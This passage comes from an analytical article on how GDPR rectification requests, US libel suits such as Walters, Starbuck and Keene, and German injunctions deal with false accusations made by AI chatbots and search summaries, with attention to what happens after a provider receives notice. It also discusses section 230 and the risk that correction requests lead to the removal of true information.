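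For sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual life, the proposal nearly settles whether developers must delete data or may just hide it. A developer that finds such data in a model would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's answers. The GDPR would then explicitly accept output filters as a substitute for changing a model. This rule would not directly cover Holmen or the caretaker, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article. But a provider could reasonably ask why it should have to do more about a false conviction than about someone's real medical history.

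### What the complaints show about rectification

A right that takes years to enforce is of little use against a false accusation. A company has at most three months to answer a request, but Schrems has waited two and a half years for a decision on his complaint about his birth date. Holmen got relief sooner, without a regulator's help, because OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT for its own reasons and the chatbot stopped calling him a murderer. Google's delisting system works much faster because the company usually decides within days and few requesters need the regulator. The three chatbot complaints are better evidence of what happens after OpenAI refuses a request than of how often it refuses.

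These cases are also far too few to measure anything, since OpenAI received tens of thousands of correction requests in 2024. The people involved had unusual access to legal help: one was a privacy campaigner, one was a privacy researcher, and one was a man whom the campaign group noyb represented. Noyb's case table shows how slowly regulators deal with AI in general. It listed 20 complaints in October 2026, nearly all about the use of people's data by Meta and Twitter. Regulators had rejected six, and 14 were pending.

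The Italian case shows more about how rectification works in practice. OpenAI first tries to correct an error and, if it can't, suppresses the person's information, which the regulator's order allowed. Correcting a model is hard and suppressing a name is easy, so someone who asks for a correction can end up with the chatbot giving no answer about them at all. That may be the best result for a private person like Holmen. But if a chatbot reports a politician's criminal conviction accurately and gets their birth date wrong, a request to correct the date could remove both.

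None of the complainants was trying to hide anything true, so the cases provide no evidence about over-removal. Article 18 of the GDPR could encourage it, however, because someone who contests the accuracy of data can have the company restrict its use while it checks. If that applied to chatbot answers, the builder in Cardiff could deny his fraud conviction and have it suppressed during the check, much as platforms take material down after a copyright notice before anyone has examined the claim. The article has exceptions for the rights of other people and for important public interests, which a provider could invoke on behalf of the builder's customers. But a provider that wanted to avoid trouble need not invoke them, and the customers would not know that anything had been withheld.

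## Libel suits over AI statements and the effect of notice

European regulators have yet to decide whether OpenAI must correct a false statement about a person. American courts have started to consider a related question, whether a company becomes liable if its system repeats a falsehood after the person has complained about it. Volokh had counted nine American libel suits over AI output by June 2026. One of them, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ended in a judgment, but Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction. In the main suits where people did complain first, judges have ruled only on whether the case may continue, and for that ruling they assume the allegations are true.

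### A judgment without a complaint

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up. Walters sued OpenAI that June. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reports that Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case at the outset. In May 2025, she ruled for OpenAI.

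The judge gave three independent reasons for her decision, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she relied on these facts: ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms mentioned inaccurate output, Riehl had the real court papers, and he quickly recognised that the answer was made up.

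Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make a company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's precautions led the industry, and Walters did not challenge him. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, so the company will probably always meet it.

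The third reason was that Walters had suffered no loss, as he admitted under questioning. He also could not get punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction or retraction, according to the ABA Journal. Since only Riehl is known to have read the answer, the case provides no evidence of what OpenAI does when someone complains.

### How a complaint changes the question of fault

Under American libel law, a publisher's liability depends on what it knew, or should have known, when it published. A private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood) by "clear and convincing" evidence. A complaint to the publisher can help a plaintiff prove either negligence or actual malice.

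For negligence, a formula by the American judge Learned Hand shows why. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, L is the harm it would prevent, and P is the probability of that harm without it. Suppose that blocking one false statement costs $50 in staff time and that the statement would do $10,000 of damage. The company should then block it if P is above 0.5%. Before anyone complains, the chance that a chatbot will accuse a particular person of a particular invented crime is far lower than that. A complaint with a link to the chat shows that the system has already produced the statement once. Courts don't always do this sum (Cason compared OpenAI with the rest of its industry), but after a complaint it is much harder to argue that a careful company would have done nothing.

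A complaint matters even more for proving actual malice. According to a passage of the ruling quoted by AEI, an American think tank, Walters failed because he had "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. General knowledge that models hallucinate was not enough. A letter that identifies the false answer can give the company the specific knowledge it lacked, which is the premise of Volokh's proposal. In Reason (2025), the magazine that hosts his blog, he wrote that this reasoning might apply to a later suit against Google.

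A newspaper has usually printed a mistake before it discovers it, so what it learns afterwards is weak evidence of its state of mind when it published. A chatbot publishes a new answer each time someone asks, so after a complaint the AI company has been warned before the chatbot repeats the statement. This gives a complaint more legal force against an AI company than against a newspaper.

Two things limit that force. First, a complaint alone doesn't prove that a statement is false. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that a bare denial need not make a publisher doubt its story, because people routinely deny accusations. The caretaker in York would do much better to send evidence than to insist that he is innocent. The builder in Cardiff has no honest evidence to send, so his complaint could create little legal risk for a provider that looked into it.

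The other limit is that a public figure must show that the particular people responsible for the publication, not just the company, knew it was false. At a newspaper these are the reporter and editor, but nobody writes or approves a chatbot's answer. If a complaint reaches a lawyer who never speaks to the engineers, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

### Starbuck's posts and letters to Google

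Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. The judge in his suit, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, took the facts from his complaint and stressed that she was not endorsing them. They include four notices to Google over 20 months:

- On 13 December 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely tied him to a notorious white supremacist. He tagged Google, its chief executive and a chief scientist. A Google employee contacted him the same day.
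- On 22 February 2024, he posted again and tagged a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who began to follow his account. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
- On 31 July and 12 August 2025, he sent written notices that reached Google's legal department.

The suit is about 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after all four notices. They include accusations of rape, an assault conviction and a shooting. Google does not contend that any of them is true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesman publicly said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had dealt with in 2023. That reply does not address the 22 statements, all of which were allegedly made in 2025.

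Seventeen of the 22 statements appeared within 15 days of the second letter to Google. A statement that appears two days after a letter is very weak evidence that the company ignored the letter. If the law gave companies a month to act, as the GDPR does, only four of the statements would have come after the deadline.

It is also unclear how many of these statements repeat something Starbuck had already complained about. The claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears four times in 13 days in the list, and accusations of stalking and of sexual assault by several women also recur. Others, such as the shooting, appear only once. A filter built from his first complaint would have blocked the claim linking him to the white supremacist but not the one about the shooting. Nobody outside the case knows which falsehoods the two letters named, because neither side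 gave the letters to the court.

Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled. This is a serious objection to treating the 22 statements as a measure of recurrence, because someone who asks a chatbot leading questions every day will collect more falsehoods than an ordinary user would see. But Starbuck also describes two people who approached him in 2025 because they had read such claims.

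On 24 July 2026, Adams let the whole suit go forward. She found it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods, that they reached the people responsible, and that those people could have acted and did not. She also said that a refusal to retract can support an inference of actual malice, and she would not assume that Google's legal department had no responsibility for the company's AI output. To go forward in Delaware, a claim need only be possible, which is a lower standard than in federal courts. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

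She applied the same generous standard to two claims that came from the chatbot itself. It had allegedly told Starbuck that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, and that its makers had engineered it to damage people like him. Volokh called statements of this kind red herrings, and he is surely right, since a chatbot that invents a criminal record can also invent a user count. Google's logs would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

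### Keene's three complaints

According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Jimmy Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries in May and June 2025 described him as serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited Wikipedia, but its article did not contain these claims. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997. He later helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and his conviction was expunged. Google's system had probably confused him with Hall.

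Keene says he complained on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. The 27 June summary came almost four weeks after his second complaint. It answered the question "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" instead of a search for his net worth, and added the claim that he was in prison in Butner, North Carolina.

Keene's amended complaint of October 2026 alleges that the errors continued. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists a summary from 15 June 2026 that again said he was serving a life sentence in Butner, nearly a year after his last known complaint. If Keene can prove it, this is the clearest case so far of a provider admitting an error and then repeating it. Summaries from July and September called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a former drug "kingpin". These are weaker examples because they exaggerate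 something true, and because his original complaints were about a murder conviction and a life sentence.

Google argued that its summaries carry a warning that they may include mistakes, and that anyone could have checked the linked article. Judge Thomas Durkin rejected both arguments at this stage. Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no warning, so whether one appeared was a factual dispute that Durkin could not yet decide. He reasoned that a link to Wikipedia makes a false summary more convincing, because readers will assume that the summary reflects the article. He also distinguished *Walters*, in which Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot that he knew made things up, because someone who types a name into Google expects facts.

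On 14 September 2026, the judge let Keene sue over three of the four original statements. The fourth, that a court had convicted Keene of drug trafficking, is close to what Keene once admitted. Keene will have to prove actual malice because Keene is a limited public figure.

The dispute over warnings will partly determine how much legal force a complaint has. If a general warning were a complete defence, a company could ignore every complaint without legal risk. Volokh has long argued that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know the risk of error is considerable. Durkin's reasoning supports the same view for search summaries, although he has not ruled on whether a warning would change the outcome if one did appear.

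### A settlement, a business and a misread judgment

Six months before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had also placed him at the Capitol riot. He said he had first complained to Meta in August 2024. After he sued in April 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly and conceded that an earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. He agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI, and no payment has become public. He got an apology and an advisory role, which no request form offers, but because the case settled, no court will examine why the first fix failed.

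According to his other suit, Google's AI made the same false claim about the riot that same month. One company's correction does not change another company's systems. News coverage of the Meta suit may have worsened the problem by putting his name next to the riot in many new articles, though nobody has tested this.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that it lost customers because Google showed searchers a summary containing the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. Google moved the case to federal court, and Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. A federal judge agreed because Google had missed a deadline. There is no known ruling on the libel claim. A business can use cancelled contracts as evidence, so its losses are much easier to prove than Starbuck's fear of being attacked.

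Two suits from June 2026 involve subtler errors. Reason (2026) describes one by Sergii Grybniak, whom the US securities regulator had charged with fraud and with breaking registration rules. A court ruled against him on registration but not on fraud. He alleges that an AI summary overstated what official documents said about him. To judge a complaint like this, a provider's reviewer would have to read a court decision and understand the difference between the two charges. Removing all mention of the case would be easier, but it would hide the ruling that he broke the registration rules.

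### German courts and a warning letter

German courts have acted faster. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, to stop repeating a claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement.

In 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google over an AI-generated search summary about the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When people searched for either name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summary began by confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the court found Google had confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year, and Google had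 not corrected the summary, according to ASIS International (2026). Google planned to appeal.

This is the nearest thing to a judicial finding on what a provider did after notice. But Google may have been liable even without the letter. Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* explains that the court classified Google as a direct infringer because the summary was its own content. In 2013, Germany's highest civil court had held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions only once Google knew they were unlawful. Direct liability is stricter, since a company can be ordered to stop even if nobody has warned it. The company would also be held to a promise it cannot technically guarantee, because corrections to AI systems often don't last.

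English law is less settled. Binns and Edwards describe a 2009 decision that Google was not the publisher of the snippets in its search results, even after a complaint. The judge observed that Google could not press a button to keep the words from ever appearing again. The Court of Appeal later held in *Tamiz v Google* that a company hosting a blog could become a publisher once it had notice. If courts follow *Tamiz* for chatbots, the provider would be liable from the caretaker's first complaint.

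| Case | False statement | Notice | What followed | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Embezzlement | None before the suit | No repetition known | Judgment for OpenAI |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Part in the Capitol riot | August 2024, as alleged | A fix, which Meta conceded was inadequate | Settled |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Rape, assault, a shooting and others | Two posts and two letters, as alleged | 22 more statements, as alleged | May proceed |
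| *Keene v. Google* | Life sentence for murder | Three complaints, as alleged | Apologies, then repetition, as alleged | May proceed in part |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | State lawsuit against the company | No details have come to light | Lost customers, as alleged | Back in state court |
| Campact and xAI | Public funding | No details have come to light | No details have come to light | Interim order against xAI |
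| Munich publishers and Google | Dubious business practices | Cease-and-desist letter | No correction | Temporary injunction |

### Does section 230 protect AI output?

All of the American reasoning about notice depends on section 230 not applying. The *Zeran* court held that the section protected AOL even after a complaint, so if it covered chatbots, a provider could ignore a letter like Starbuck's without becoming liable for libel.

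Section 230 protects an internet company from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The company counts as a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the section therefore does not protect AI-generated falsehoods. Henderson and colleagues also think it is unlikely to protect language models, and Binns and Edwards describe this as the scholarly consensus.

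AI companies could still argue that section 230 protects them, and their argument is strongest for summaries of retrieved pages. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that section 230 protected Google when a search snippet put a man's name next to words about indecency with a child. The words came from a different case on the same page, and Google's software had only joined two extracts with an ellipsis. An AI company could say that its summary also just rearranges other people's text. But other people had written all the words in Google's snippet, whereas no web page had stated that Keene was serving a life sentence for murder. A company has a much better claim to protection if its chatbot quotes an article word for word.

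Courts have barely addressed whether section 230 protects AI output. Google did not rely on section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that in *Bouck*, a case involving advertising on social media, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that generative AI tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling was early and does not bind other courts. AI companies may therefore not have the section 230 protection that the James Madison Institute proposes to remove under certain conditions.

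### A correction system without rules

The law on fault and the probable absence of section 230 protection together already give AI companies a reason to act on complaints, and some evidently do. OpenAI filtered statements about Brian Hood within the 28 days he had set, and Binns and Edwards report that he apparently dropped his case in February 2024. Meta tried a fix for Starbuck, and Google allegedly apologised to Keene three times.

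This amounts to an informal version of notice and takedown, with no required form, deadline or duty to explain a decision. Replying to a complaint can also hurt a company in court. Google's alleged apologies are now central to Keene's case because they suggest that Google knew the statements were false. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to send template replies that admit nothing. Ignoring complaints is also risky, because a refusal to retract can count as evidence of actual malice. The safest course for the company is to suppress the statement quickly and say as little as possible, which makes it harder for anyone to find out whether the statement was true.

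The suits can't show how often this informal system works, because people whose complaints succeed have no reason to sue. If 1,000 people sent lawyers' letters and the corrections held for 950 of them, any suits over repetition would come from the other 50, and each would involve a failed correction.

Libel suits also don't address over-removal. If the builder hired a lawyer to deny his conviction and the provider removed the true statement about it, nobody would have grounds for a libel suit.

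The people who sue are also unusual in how well known they are and how much money they seek. They include a radio host, the subject of a television series and an activist with a large following. A Google employee contacted Starbuck on the day of his first post, which the caretaker could hardly expect. Fame gets a complaint noticed, but it also brings the actual malice standard, so a private person with the same evidence would have a better chance of winning. Starbuck asked for $15 million, and Keene's amended complaint mentions both $2.5 million and what appears to be $250 million. A provider may take much more care over such claims than over the tens of thousands of correction requests that OpenAI receives in a year.

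### A lawsuit or a request form

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence. Starbuck may learn who read his letters, what they did about them and how many users saw the false statements. Request forms don't give access to such records, and researchers have no other way to see what happens inside a company after a complaint. A court can also award damages, and other companies can learn from its ruling what to expect. Under the Munich order, Google faces a fine if it repeats the statements.

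A form is better than a lawsuit for most people who only want a statement removed. It costs nothing, and the requester doesn't have to prove fault or financial loss. It also works for errors that harm nobody's reputation, such as the wrong birth date in Schrems's complaint. Walters spent almost two years on a case he lost, against at least six lawyers from three firms. Starbuck waited nine months to learn that his suit could continue.

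Suing also spreads the accusation. Adams had to list all 22 statements in a public opinion, where search engines and chatbots can find them next to Starbuck's name. Someone like Holmen, with no public profile, might reasonably prefer a private request to a widely known lawsuit over false accusations of murder.

Lawsuits do benefit readers in one way, because they are a poor tool for hiding the truth. If the builder sued over an accurate answer about his fraud, the provider could defeat him by producing the record of his conviction, and the press could report the hearing. He would also risk paying the provider's legal costs. Sending a lawyer's letter or a request form would carry much less risk for him, unless someone at the company looked up the conviction.
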